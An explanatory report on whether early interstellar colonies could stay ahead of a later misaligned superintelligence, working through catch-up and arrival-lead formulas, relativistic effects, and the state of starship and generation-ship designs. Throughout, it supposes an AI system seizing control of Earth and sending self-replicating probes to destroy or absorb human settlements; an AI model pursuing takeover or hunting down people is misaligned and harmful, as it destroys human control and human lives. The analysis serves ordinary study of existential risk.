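# Whether early interstellar colonies can outrun a later, faster-expanding superintelligence

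## The idea of a colony as a refuge from superintelligence

A space refuge is a settlement away from Earth that could carry humanity on if a catastrophe destroyed civilisation at home. Its advocates have usually had asteroid impacts and world wars in mind, but some people now hope that a refuge around another star would also protect its inhabitants from a misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people at practically every kind of intellectual work, including science, engineering and strategy. It is misaligned when its goals conflict with what people want or need. Fortune (2023) quoted a blog post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Fortune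 (2026) reported a Google DeepMind executive's view that the odds of AI causing human extinction are not zero.

A colony may not be a safe refuge, because a superintelligence able to take Earth from its inhabitants could presumably also build faster spacecraft than the settlers had. The settlers would have left earlier, so whether the colony escapes depends on when each side departs, how fast each travels and how far away the colony is.

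### The exchange at SpaceX

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from a 2012 lunch at SpaceX's headquarters between Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI industry based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes their conversation. Musk explained the plan to colonise Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that it would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity on Mars as well. Musk had not considered that danger and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

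Other accounts differ in some details, including which of the two men first spoke of the danger. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023), gives the year, the length of the silence (almost a minute) and the size of the investment ($5 million). In this version, Hassabis adds AI to Musk's list of threats but does not say that it could follow people to Mars. In a *Vanity Fair* article of March 2017, in an extract republished by Taylor, Musk raises the danger himself. Hassabis says he is developing artificial superintelligence, and Musk answers that this is one reason to settle Mars, which would serve as a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis, amused, says that AI would follow. The article also includes Musk's reply that in some scenarios it would not.

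Thiel has since claimed that the remark eventually ended Musk's faith in Mars. Hot Air's *Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Mars as the New Frontier* (2025) reproduces interview passages in which Thiel says Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point. This is Thiel's interpretation of a friend's views, and it concerns politics as much as survival. According to UnHerd (2025), Thiel said Musk feared that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow settlers to Mars. But Musk's public statements suggest he has not given up on Mars. UnHerd also reports that in May 2025 he was still calling a Mars colony essential to civilisation's long-term survival. In a December 2026 interview, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said he wanted copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space.

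By 2023, according to Isaacson, Musk was also speculating about how long people had to build a self-sustaining Mars colony before an AI disaster destroyed civilisation on Earth. Isaacson quotes him calling the journey "far more pressing" than his work on Twitter. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that he told The Economist in July 2026 that machines would be smarter than people within five years and that people would no longer run the world within ten. Those forecasts leave little time to build a Mars colony, and nobody will have sent people to another star by then.

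### Ord's correlation claim

The philosopher Toby Ord generalized Hassabis's point in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's survival. Ord grants that spreading out protects against disasters that strike each place independently. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-ten chance of destroying each settlement over some period. If the chances are independent, the probability of losing all five of five settlements is one in 100,000. If the disaster always strikes every settlement or none, the probability stays at one in ten however many settlements there are.

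Ord treats disease, war and tyranny as partly correlated risks, since trouble in one settlement makes trouble in the others somewhat more likely. He calls unaligned AGI "almost completely correlated" across planets, along with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter. He concludes that settling space helps but falls well short of making humanity secure.

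Ord's "almost completely" allows some chance that a colony survives after Earth falls to a superintelligence. Let q be the probability that the colony falls, given that Earth has fallen. If Earth's own risk is 10%, the chance of losing both is 10% times q. The colony halves the risk of extinction from this cause if q is 0.5, but hardly reduces it if q is 0.95. Ord's claim implies that q is close to 1, but he writes about planets in general and gives no figures for distance or travel time. A colony ship with a long enough head start might lower q, and the case for leaving early depends on how much it would lower q.

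*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a lower q on the grounds that a misaligned AI that spreads as information needs someone at the other end to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth precisely to get away from its civilisation, and they could refuse all contact. The essay concedes that a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into listening, but with enough settlements only a few would have to keep refusing. This is a reasonable answer to infection by radio, but radio silence would not stop a probe. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI that wanted the settlers dead would need no receiver, because an automated probe is far easier to send over a long distance than a human colony.

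A research paper reposted as *Why Humanity’s Slow Space Progress Lags AI* similarly argues that the threats from AI become less severe once people and AI no longer share the same limited space, because a single disaster is then less likely to destroy every settlement. This holds only while the AI stays where it is, and some of the people building rockets intend to take it with them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports Musk saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. A colony might also build its own misaligned system, and a head start over Earth's would not protect it from that.

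### Probes, distances and speeds

Self-replicating probes make pursuit plausible. A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that travels to another star, mines asteroids or planets there, and uses the material to build an industry and more probes. The part that does the building is called the replicator. Because the replicator makes everything else at the destination, the sender has to launch very little, and a single successful arrival can be enough to take over a whole planetary system. The pursuer is the group of probes that a misaligned superintelligence sends after a colony. The colony ship is the vessel that carries people, or the means to raise them, to another star.

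*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* sorts catastrophes by how far they can spread and puts self-replicating probes in the widest class, threats to an entire galactic civilisation. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war stay on one planet, and stellar explosions reach a limited number of systems. Replicating probes have no such limit, since each new system supplies the material for the next launch. The essay rates them as certainly possible and gives them a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if released. The figures for superintelligence are 100% and 80%. The essay presents these numbers as one person's guesses, and the reason for the ranking does not depend on them.

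Light travels through empty space at 299,792 kilometres per second, a speed written as c. A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Mars is between 3 and 22 light-minutes from Earth, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, about 100,000 times the greatest distance to Mars.

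That ratio explains why Hassabis's remark was so hard to answer at lunch, and why it is harder to apply to the stars. Present-day rockets reach Mars in well under a year. A Mars colony founded fifty years before a takeover would have that long to grow, but it would gain almost nothing from its distance. The outer planets are little better, since a current spacecraft needs only about ten years to reach Pluto, as another comment under *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out. Proxima is different because even light takes more than four years to get there, and no pursuer can travel faster than light.

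How much worse it does depends on its speed, and near c the price of speed climbs steeply. The Lorentz factor, written as the Greek letter gamma, measures this:

gamma = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the speed of the craft. At everyday speeds gamma is almost exactly 1, and it grows without limit as v approaches c. The kinetic energy of a craft of mass m is (gamma − 1) × mc². Clocks on board also slow by a factor of gamma, so a trip that takes ten years by Earth's calendar takes ten years divided by gamma on the craft. The table applies this to a flight to Proxima at constant speed, leaving out the time needed to speed up and brake.

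| Speed | Gamma | Kinetic energy, in units of mc² | Years to Proxima, Earth's calendar | Years on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 0.155 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.8c | 1.67 | 0.667 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 6.09 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

A pursuer travelling at 0.99c instead of 0.8c needs about nine times as much energy and reaches Proxima one year sooner. A kilogram at 0.99c carries as much kinetic energy as 130 megatons of TNT releases. So over short interstellar distances, a pursuer has little reason to travel very close to the speed of light. Over a thousand light-years, the same increase in speed would save about 240 years, which might be worth the extra energy.

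### Assumptions

Three assumptions make it possible to address the refuge question with arithmetic. The first is that nothing, including ships and messages, travels faster than light. A colony at Proxima therefore cannot learn of a takeover on Earth until at least 4.25 years after it happens.

The most disputable of the three assumptions is that the superintelligence pursues the colony. One commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* thinks it very unlikely that every misaligned AI would want to hunt down tiny remnants of humanity, and the essay's author replies that an AI which attacked hermit settlements would need "a strange set of motives". But the same commenter points out that one could equally ask why an AI would kill isolated islanders on Earth, and that a likely reason, such as wanting all available matter for computing, would apply to a distant colony too. Pursuit in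 this sense requires neither hatred nor knowledge of the colony, since probes spreading from star to star in search of raw material would reach the settlers' system anyway. A misaligned AI might still have no interest in space, or might break down after its victory, and a self-sufficient colony would then be safe from it however short its head start. This report assumes pursuit because the length of the head start matters only if the AI pursues the colony.

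Finally, all times are given in the frame of Earth and the colony. Neighbouring stars move relative to one another at tens of kilometres per second, around a ten-thousandth of c, so clocks in the two places agree closely enough to share a frame. Less time passes on board a fast probe, but this doesn't affect who arrives first.

### What "outrun" can mean

People who hope to outrun a superintelligence may have any of three outcomes in mind, and a colony can achieve one without the others.

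A colony arrives first if its ship reaches the star and the settlers found the colony before any pursuer gets there. Even this is not guaranteed. A ship cruising at 0.1c takes 42.5 years to reach Proxima. A pursuer that left thirty years later at 0.99c would arrive about eight years before the settlers. The settlers arrive first only if their head start (T), the number of years between the two departures, is greater than the difference in travel times.

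A colony would need much more than a head start to escape a superintelligence permanently. A faster pursuer gains on a slower ship as long as both keep flying, so any fixed head start eventually runs out, and a colony that has settled on a planet is no longer fleeing. The colony would stay safe only if the pursuer failed on the way, never found it, or could not reach it because it lay beyond the reachability horizon. This is the distance past which nothing launched now can ever arrive, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

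A colony that the superintelligence catches might still survive if it is strong enough to defend itself. Its chances depend on its lead at arrival (L), the number of years between its founding and the pursuer's appearance, and on what the settlers have built in that time. *Space settlement and the time of perils* notes that scholars of war who find the idea of an offence–defence balance useful mostly think it favours the defender, and suggests that this is even more likely to hold across interstellar distances. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues the opposite, that at the limits of technology the power to destroy outgrows any defence, and cites nuclear weapons. Both extrapolate from wars between humans, in which neither side was vastly more intelligent than the other. Even if defenders have the advantage, settlers need time to build defences. A few hundred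 settlers may still be assembling greenhouses ten years after landing, and a replicator could overwhelm them even though they arrived first.

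## When a later, faster pursuer catches up

*Motion with Constant Acceleration*, a section of a free OpenStax university textbook, shows how to solve a "two-body pursuit problem", in which one moving object chases another. One example would be a superintelligence's probes chasing a colony ship. If both craft hold a constant speed, the outcome depends only on the colony ship's cruise speed (v1), the pursuer's cruise speed (v2) and the head start (T). The head start is the sum of the takeover gap (G), the time between the ship's departure and the superintelligence's takeover on Earth, and the build-up time (B), the time the superintelligence then needs to launch its first fast probes.

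Nobody has built an interstellar colony ship, so estimates of v1 have to come from designs. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that a 50-year flight to Proxima needs 0.085c, about 1,500 times the speed of Voyager 1. Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, would have weighed over 50,000 tonnes at the start and accelerated a 450-tonne payload to 0.123c. A fission-fragment rocket, which uses the debris of split atoms as its exhaust, might reach Proxima in about a thousand years on optimistic assumptions, at an average speed of 0.004c. By these standards, 0.1c is fast for a colony ship, 0.01c is modest, and 0.5c is far beyond any of these rockets.

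The range for v2 is 0.5c to 0.99c. *Testing Black Holes with Interstellar Missions* (2026) finds no specific technical obstacle to using a beam from home to accelerate very small probes to 0.9c, though higher speeds cost more.

### Catching a ship in flight

Let t be the number of years since the colony ship left. With distances in light-years and speeds as fractions of c, the ship is then v1 × t light-years from Earth. The pursuer has been flying for only t − T years, so it is v2 × (t − T) light-years out. It catches the ship when the two distances are equal:

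v1 × t = v2 × (t − T)

Solving for t gives the date of the catch, counted from the ship's departure:

t = v2 × T / (v2 − v1)

Multiplying by v1 gives the distance from Earth at which it happens:

catch-up distance = v1 × v2 × T / (v2 − v1)

When the pursuer leaves, the ship is v1 × T light-years ahead. In Earth's frame, the gap closes at v2 − v1, so the chase lasts v1 × T / (v2 − v1) years. Subtracting the speeds is valid even near c because both are measured in the same frame. The settlers would measure a different speed for the approaching pursuer, because relativity combines speeds differently when changing frames.

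Take a ship at 0.1c with a head start of 50 years. It is 5 light-years out when the pursuer leaves.

| Pursuer's speed | Length of the chase (years) | Years since the ship left | Distance from Earth (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 12.5 | 62.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.8c | 7.1 | 57.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.99c | 5.6 | 55.6 | 5.6 |

The fastest pursuer flies almost twice as fast as the slowest, yet the ship gets only 0.7 light-years less far. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the formula by v2:

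catch-up distance = v1 × T / (1 − v1/v2)

The numerator is the distance the ship has covered before the chase begins, and the pursuer's speed matters only through the ratio v1/v2. If the pursuer travels at 0.5c, the ratio is 0.2 and the ship gets 25% farther than its 5-light-year head start before it is caught. At 0.99c the ship gets 11% farther, and a pursuer travelling at c would give almost the same result. So once the pursuer is several times faster than the ship, an increase from 0.8c to 0.99c barely changes how far the ship gets.

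The pursuer's speed matters a great deal if it is close to the ship's. A ship at 0.4c with the same 50-year head start gets 100 light-years from Earth before a 0.5c pursuer catches it, but only 34 light-years against a pursuer at 0.99c. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) considers groups fleeing pursuers through space and finds that one of their two most likely options is an exodus at a significant fraction of light speed. A fusion rocket at 0.1c is too slow for such an escape.

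The two speeds would also be close if the pursuer were slow. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which tries to explain why astronomers see no alien civilisations, models AI-run expansion with 10-kilogram probes that cruise at 0.01c to 0.1c. A ship travelling at 0.085c with a 50-year head start would get 28 light-years away before a 0.1c pursuer caught it, compared with 4.6 light-years for a 0.99c pursuer. Settlers shouldn't count on such a slow pursuer, because the paper calls its lower speed conservative and treats even the energy for 0.1c as negligible for an advanced civilisation. Its probes can take ten million years to cross the galaxy because nothing in the model requires them to go faster.

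### Reaching a star first

A pursuer that knows where the settlers are going can fly there and wait for them, so it doesn't have to find their ship in deep space.

Let D be the distance to the destination. The ship arrives D/v1 years after it leaves. The pursuer leaves T years later and needs D/v2 years for the trip, so it arrives at T + D/v2. The ship gets there first if D/v1 is smaller than T + D/v2, which rearranges to:

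T > D × (1/v1 − 1/v2)

Solving the inequality for D shows, in agreement with the catch-up formula, that the ship is first to reach every star nearer than the catch-up distance and none beyond it. The 0.1c ship with a 50-year head start therefore reaches Proxima, 4.25 light-years away, before all three pursuers.

The next table gives the head start, in years, that a ship needs to arrive first.

| Distance (light-years) | Ship's speed | Against 0.5c | Against 0.8c | Against 0.99c |
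|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 0.01c | 417 | 420 | 421 |
| 4.25 | 0.1c | 34 | 37 | 38 |
| 4.25 | 0.5c | any | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.01c | 980 | 988 | 990 |
| 10 | 0.1c | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.5c | any | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.01c | 9,800 | 9,875 | 9,899 |
| 100 | 0.1c | 800 | 875 | 899 |
| 100 | 0.5c | any | 75 | 99 |

("Any" means that the speeds are equal, so whoever leaves first arrives first.)

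The head start a ship needs depends mainly on its own speed. Going from 0.01c to 0.1c cuts the head start needed for Proxima by about 380 years, while varying the pursuer's speed across its whole range changes it by only four years. The fission-fragment rocket would take a thousand years to reach Proxima and would need a head start of more than 990 years. Daedalus would take 48 years to reach Barnard's Star, the target of the design study, and would need a 42-year head start against a pursuer travelling at 0.99c.

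The arguments for slow travel seem right for exploration, but refugees in a slow ship would give the superintelligence centuries to overtake them. Bailer-Jones asks whether anyone really needs to arrive within a human lifetime, and suggests that thinking in generations might make interstellar flight easier. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson making a similar argument, that interstellar distances do not stop a species with millions of years available.

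### The same race from the pursuer's side

A report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute contains the same inequality with the sign reversed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks how a technologically mature civilisation could settle the universe as fast as possible, and when it would pay to wait for a better ship. In the notation used for the colony, Sandberg's rule is that a ship launched T years late still arrives first if:

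D × (1/v1 − 1/v2) > T

Settlers arrive first only if their head start exceeds the quantity on the left. If they leave for a star 100 light-years away at 0.1c, a superintelligence with 0.5c probes can wait almost 800 years before launching them and still arrive first, and one with 0.99c probes can wait almost 900.

Sandberg applies the rule to a journey of a billion light-years at speeds near c, where waiting one year is worthwhile if it raises the speed by about a billionth of c. In an example race over 200 light-years, one group leaves at once at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group leaving at the same time could reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby systems and then launches a much faster ship, it can arrive after 214 years. It loses if it spends more than 40 years gathering. The delay rule gives about the same limit, since even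 a ship at light speed could wait at most 200 × (1/0.83 − 1) = 41 years without losing.

Sandberg assumes that whoever claims a system keeps it, because the owner could destroy the system's resources before an invader could take them. Under that assumption, arriving a day before the pursuer is as good as arriving a century before. But this threat would not deter a superintelligence that wants the settlers dead or does not mind losing one system's resources, so the size of the colony's lead also matters.

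### The lead at arrival

The lead at arrival (L) is the pursuer's arrival date minus the ship's:

L = T + D/v2 − D/v1

Suppose a 0.99c pursuer launches 50 years (T) after a 0.1c ship bound for Proxima. The trip takes the ship 42.5 years and the pursuer 4.3, so the settlers' lead is 50 + 4.3 − 42.5 = 11.8 years. A negative lead means the pursuer arrives first.

*Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) gives the distances of other nearby stars with known planets. The table below shows the lead in years for the same ship and 50-year head start.

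| Star | Distance (light-years) | Against 0.5c | Against 0.8c | Against 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 | 16.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Barnard's Star | 5.96 | 2.3 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Lalande 21185 | 8.30 | −16.4 | −22.7 | −24.7 |
| GJ 887 | 10.72 | −35.7 | −43.8 | −46.4 |

Barnard's Star is the only case here where the winner depends on the pursuer's speed, because the star lies between the shortest and longest catch-up distances. Even if the settlers got there first, the pursuer would arrive only about two years later. The pursuer reaches Lalande 21185 first at all three speeds.

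For settlers who have yet to leave, a more distant colony is less safe, although people tend to assume the opposite. Every additional light-year adds 1/v1 years to the ship's journey and 1/v2 years to the pursuer's. A ship at 0.1c takes ten more years and the pursuer takes one or two, so the settlers lose eight or nine years of lead. At 0.01c they lose 98 or 99. This is true however large the head start is. Suppose settlers leave Earth at 0.1c, 1,100 years before a pursuer follows at 0.99c. If they settle 100 light-years away, they arrive a century before the pursuer leaves Earth and have 201 years at the colony before it reaches them. At Proxima, they would have 1,062.

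Distance does help a colony that already exists, since its settlers have finished their slow journey and only the pursuer still has to make one. The formula can be split to show this. Write F for the years between the colony's founding and the pursuer's launch, which equals T − D/v1. Then:

L = F + D/v2

A colony founded in the year the pursuer leaves (F = 0) still has D/v2 years before the pursuer arrives. At Proxima, that is 8.5 years if the pursuer travels at 0.5c and 4.3 years at 0.99c. At 100 light-years, it is 200 years and 101 years. Distance therefore helps an old, remote colony, but a ship travelling at 0.1c takes a thousand years to get 100 light-years out.

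If braking or interstellar dust, for instance, limited the pursuer's speed, distant colonies would benefit most. Cutting v2 from 0.99c to 0.5c adds D × (1/0.5 − 1/0.99) to the lead, or about one year per light-year of distance, regardless of the settlers' own speed and head start. That is 4.2 years at Proxima and 99 years at 100 light-years.

At least for the nearest stars, settlers would gain more from a faster ship than from a slower pursuer. The Proxima colony's lead against a 0.99c pursuer was 11.8 years, and doubling the ship's speed to 0.2c raises that lead to 33 years. Leaving earlier can also help more, because each year added to the head start adds a year of lead. Leaving ten years earlier gives a lead of 21.8 years.

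### Whether to leave now or wait for a faster ship

Waiting lets settlers leave with a better engine, but it shortens their head start. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew flies for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds it full of people who left later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this problem an incentive trap. Voyagers who expect a later ship to overtake them have a reason to stay at home, and if everyone in a civilisation reasons this way, it may put off leaving.

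In *The Wait Calculation*, Kennedy (2013) found that the total of waiting time and travel time has a minimum. A ship that leaves too early travels slowly, and after a certain date waiting adds more time than the extra speed saves. Since a ship that leaves at the best time arrives before one that leaves at any other, Kennedy concludes that colonisers must treat their departure date as a significant risk in itself.

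*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) updates the calculation with newer figures and corrects it for speeds near c. The top speed of human vehicles grew by 4.72% a year from an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1, doubling about every 15 years. If that growth continued and today's best ship took 100 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the quickest plan would be to wait 33 years, leave at 19.6% of c and arrive 55 years from now. Once the trip takes less than about 22 years, waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival.

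The calculation applies directly to a refuge. The pursuer's arrival date at a given star depends on when the superintelligence launches its probes and how fast they fly, not on when the settlers left. The settlers therefore get the longest lead by founding the colony as early as possible, which is the date Kennedy and Heller minimise, even if that means leaving later in a faster ship. Suppose that the pursuer leaves Earth 60 years from now at 0.99c and reaches Alpha Centauri in year 64. Settlers who leave today arrive in year 100, 36 years after the pursuer. Settlers who wait 33 years arrive in year 55, nine years before the pursuer.

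A serious drawback of waiting is that if the takeover comes in year 20, the people who waited are still on Earth. Those who left at once are only a fifth of the way to Alpha Centauri, and a fast pursuer would get there decades before them. But if the superintelligence did not pursue anyone, those who left would live, and the people who waited might not. So the case for leaving at once in a slow ship depends on the hope that the superintelligence will not pursue them.

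Heller does not claim that the historical growth will continue, and warns that small changes in the growth rate alter the results dramatically. The paper applied its figures to Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny sails to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. *Testing Black Holes with Interstellar Missions* reports that Starshot's backers abandoned it in September 2025. Steady growth is also a poor model of the pursuer. At 0.2c a ship needs 21.5 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so by Heller's rule its passengers gain nothing by waiting. But if a superintelligence took over and suddenly jumped to 0.99c, any pursuer that left within 17 years of their departure would arrive before them.

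### Speeding up, slowing down and clocks on board

The formulas assume that each craft travels at its cruise speed from start to finish, but real craft lose time speeding up and slowing down. At speeds well below c, a craft that accelerates steadily covers half the distance it would have covered at cruise speed in the same time, so it loses half the length of the burn. Daedalus was to fire its engines for four years, so it would lose about two years. If a colony ship needed another four years to brake, it would lose four years in all, a third of the 11.8-year lead at Proxima.

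The pursuer loses time too. Gibbs (1996), in an explanation of the relativistic rocket, gives the equations for a craft that accelerates at 1 g, the strength of gravity on Earth. If it speeds up for the first half of the trip and brakes for the second, the time by Earth's calendar is:

t = √(D² + 4D/a)

Here a is the acceleration, 1.03 light-years per year squared. The trip to Proxima takes 5.9 years, compared with 4.3 at a constant 0.99c. For long trips, Messerschmitt, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel*, put the total at the light-travel time plus about two years. A probe without passengers could accelerate harder and lose less time. These corrections are too small to change any result that involves centuries, but they could easily change which side arrives first when the formulas predict a margin of only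 a year or two.

Time dilation, the slowing of clocks on a fast craft, is a more common source of confusion. The University of Illinois' *Consequences of Special Relativity* describes how physicists confirmed the effect with muons, short-lived particles that strike Earth at close to the speed of light and decay more slowly than muons at rest. In LibreTexts' *Flight Plan*, a voyage to the star Canopus, taken to be 99 light-years away, lasts 101 years by clocks on Earth and 20 years by the ship's. In Gibbs's example, a crew stops at Vega, 27 light-years away, after ageing 6.6 years while 29 years pass on Earth.

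Time dilation shortens a trip by the ship's own clock, but it doesn't make the ship arrive any earlier by clocks at the destination. Suppose a colony ship leaves Earth for Proxima at 0.5c and a pursuer follows five years later at 0.99c. In the frame of Earth and Proxima, the ship arrives 8.5 years after its departure and the pursuer arrives 9.3 years after that same departure, so the settlers have a lead of about nine months. At arrival, the ship's clock shows 7.4 years and the pursuer's shows only 0.6. Adding the five-year delay to the pursuer's travel time gives 5.6 years, which wrongly suggests that the pursuer arrives first. This calculation adds years on Earth to years on the pursuer and compares the total with years on the ship, although the three clocks run at different rates.

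Changing the frame of reference cannot reverse the result. The University of Texas' *Causality* gives the rule for the time between two events as a second observer, moving at speed v, would measure it:

new interval = gamma × old interval × (1 − u × v/c²)

In this rule, u is the distance between the two events divided by the time between them. Both arrivals happen at the same star, so u is zero and the bracket equals 1. Gamma is never less than 1, so observers in motion would measure a longer lead than the settlers do, but they would all agree on who arrived first. Colorado College's *A few words about intervals* notes that any two events a single slower-than-light traveller could attend come in the same order in every frame.

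Time dilation affects how long each craft has to last. On a 42.5-year flight to Proxima at 0.1c, the settlers age only eleven weeks less than people at home, so they need food, spare parts and working life support for nearly the whole 42.5 years. A faster pursuer benefits much more. Messerschmitt and colleagues point out that a craft's wear and its use of supplies depend on the time that passes on board. A probe sent 1,000 light-years at 0.99c takes 1,010 years by the colony's calendar, but its machinery has to survive only about 142 years.

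## How large a head start people could get

The takeover gap (G) can be positive or negative. If a colony ship left in 2050 and a superintelligence took over Earth in 2100, G would be 50 years. If the takeover came in 2040, G would be −10 years, and the settlers would be leaving a planet that people no longer controlled. Most estimates put crewed starships centuries away, and many put advanced AI within a decade. These estimates suggest that G is negative, but neither date is known, and the size of G is less certain than its sign.

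### What people can launch today

Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 km/s, and at that speed it would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima. Fermi Explorer, a proposed probe that relies on present technology, would take 80,000 years to visit a star, according to TECH+'s *星を訪ねて8万年 人類初の恒星間飛行へ、現在の技術で挑む「フェルミ・エクスプローラー」* (2026).

Bailer-Jones, writing in November 2026, judges a 50-year flight to Proxima "still well beyond our capabilities", even without a crew, and thinks it may take many decades to develop them. A fusion rocket like Daedalus, which was designed to reach 12% of the speed of light, would have to ignite 250 fuel pellets a second for four years. The National Ignition Facility, the American laser laboratory that in 2022 first got more energy out of a fusion pellet than its laser delivered, ignited one or two a day, and each released about a ten-thousandth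 of the energy that Daedalus needs. The rocket would also burn helium-3, which is so rare on Earth that people might have to mine it from the Moon's surface.

The main alternative is the laser sail, a thin reflective sheet that a laser at home pushes, so the craft carries no fuel. Accelerating a ten-gram sail to 0.085c takes about 11 gigawatt-hours of laser energy. The most powerful lasers that can run for long periods, at about one megawatt, would need nearly 500 days to deliver it, and by then the beam would have spread far wider than the sail. The push therefore has to finish within minutes, which requires something like a 100-gigawatt laser, a telescope array about a kilometre across and a sail material that does not yet exist.

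Breakthrough Starshot planned to build such a system for its tiny sails, but the project's status is disputed. In Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, its executive director, Pete Worden, says it is "on hold", and an insider puts the spending far below the promised $100 million. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026), who led the sail team, rejects reports that the backers cancelled the project. Benford says they paused it in 2024 to restructure, after a first phase that cost perhaps $25 million and found credible solutions to the main problems. Those solutions are at technology readiness level 2, the second-lowest of nine, so they are still concepts awaiting experiments.

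Whichever account is right, nobody is about to launch. Kelvin Long, a physicist who joined the project early, told Scientific American that a launch was perhaps 30 or 40 years off, and that the price of laser power would have to fall from $100 a watt to between one and five cents. That would reduce the cost of 100 gigawatts from $10 trillion to a few billion dollars. Meanwhile, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports that engineering students have flown small light sails in orbit. A new ultrathin sail material made the news in December 2026, but nobody has built a craft able to make the trip, according to *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026).

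Even a working Starshot would not provide a refuge, because it couldn't carry anyone. According to *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*, the speed a given laser can provide is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the craft's mass. A laser that pushes 3.6 grams to 0.2c would push 100 kilograms to only 0.015c. If the rule held for a ship of 25,000 tonnes, it would reach 0.0007c and take about 6,000 years to get to Proxima, where it would have no way of stopping. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) mentions worked examples of crewed sailcraft more than 100 metres across by Kevin Parkin, Starshot's system modeller, but places such craft "in future centuries".

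### Ships designed for people

The most recent crewed designs come from Project Hyperion, a competition to design generation ships, on which the first crew dies on the way and its descendants arrive. The rules asked for a habitat for 1,000 people, give or take 500, on a 250-year voyage at a few percent of the speed of light. A ship has to average 0.017c to reach Proxima in that time.

Chrysalis, a cylinder 58 kilometres long, was announced as the winner of the Project Hyperion generation ship competition in July 2025. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) gives it a speed of 0.01c and a journey of some 400 years to the planet Proxima b. Universe Today's *The Winners of the Project Hyperion Generation Ship Competition have been Announced!* puts its mass at 2.4 billion tonnes and its crew at about 600, while a press report quoted in Davies (2025), *Project Hyperion Competition Results*, puts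 the number aboard at up to 2,400. The published engine figures are also inconsistent. Universe Today describes a year of acceleration at a tenth of Earth's gravity, which would bring the ship to 0.1c and cut the trip to about 44 years. Reaching 0.01c at that acceleration would take only five weeks.

The second-placed ship houses its people in two counter-rotating rings, each 500 metres across. The third-placed ship houses them in a hollowed-out asteroid, and its team sets the departure in 2320.

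None of these designs is ready to build. The organisers told entrants to focus on the habitat and set propulsion aside, and Centauri Dreams remarks that the Chrysalis team could just as well have said the journey would take 4,000 years as 400. Life support is about as far from ready as propulsion. According to the same article, Soviet experiments kept a crew alive in a fully closed system for 180 days, and Chinese experiments did so for perhaps a year. The rules also let entrants assume that an earlier probe has given the planet an ecosystem. That probe would have to launch long before the colony ship and succeed in its work.

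### Extrapolating to a departure date

The wait calculation turns past progress into a date. Let τ₀ be the travel time with today's best craft and h the number of years in which top speed doubles. Someone who waits t years before leaving arrives after

t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

years. Waiting stops paying when the flight time has fallen to h / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time.

Kennedy assumed in 2006 that travel speeds grow by 1.4% a year, and found that the quickest way to reach Barnard's Star takes 712 years, including the wait before launch. By his formula, the wait is about 640 of those years. On the steeper historical trend that Heller used, with speed doubling every 15 years, people would reach 1% of the speed of light around 2127 and 20% in 2191.

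The following table applies the calculation to Proxima, starting from Voyager 1's speed in 2015.

| Annual growth in speed | Best year to leave | Speed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Kennedy) | 2514 | 0.06c | 2586 |
| 3% | 2275 | 0.13c | 2309 |
| 4.72% (Heller) | 2191 | 0.20c | 2213 |

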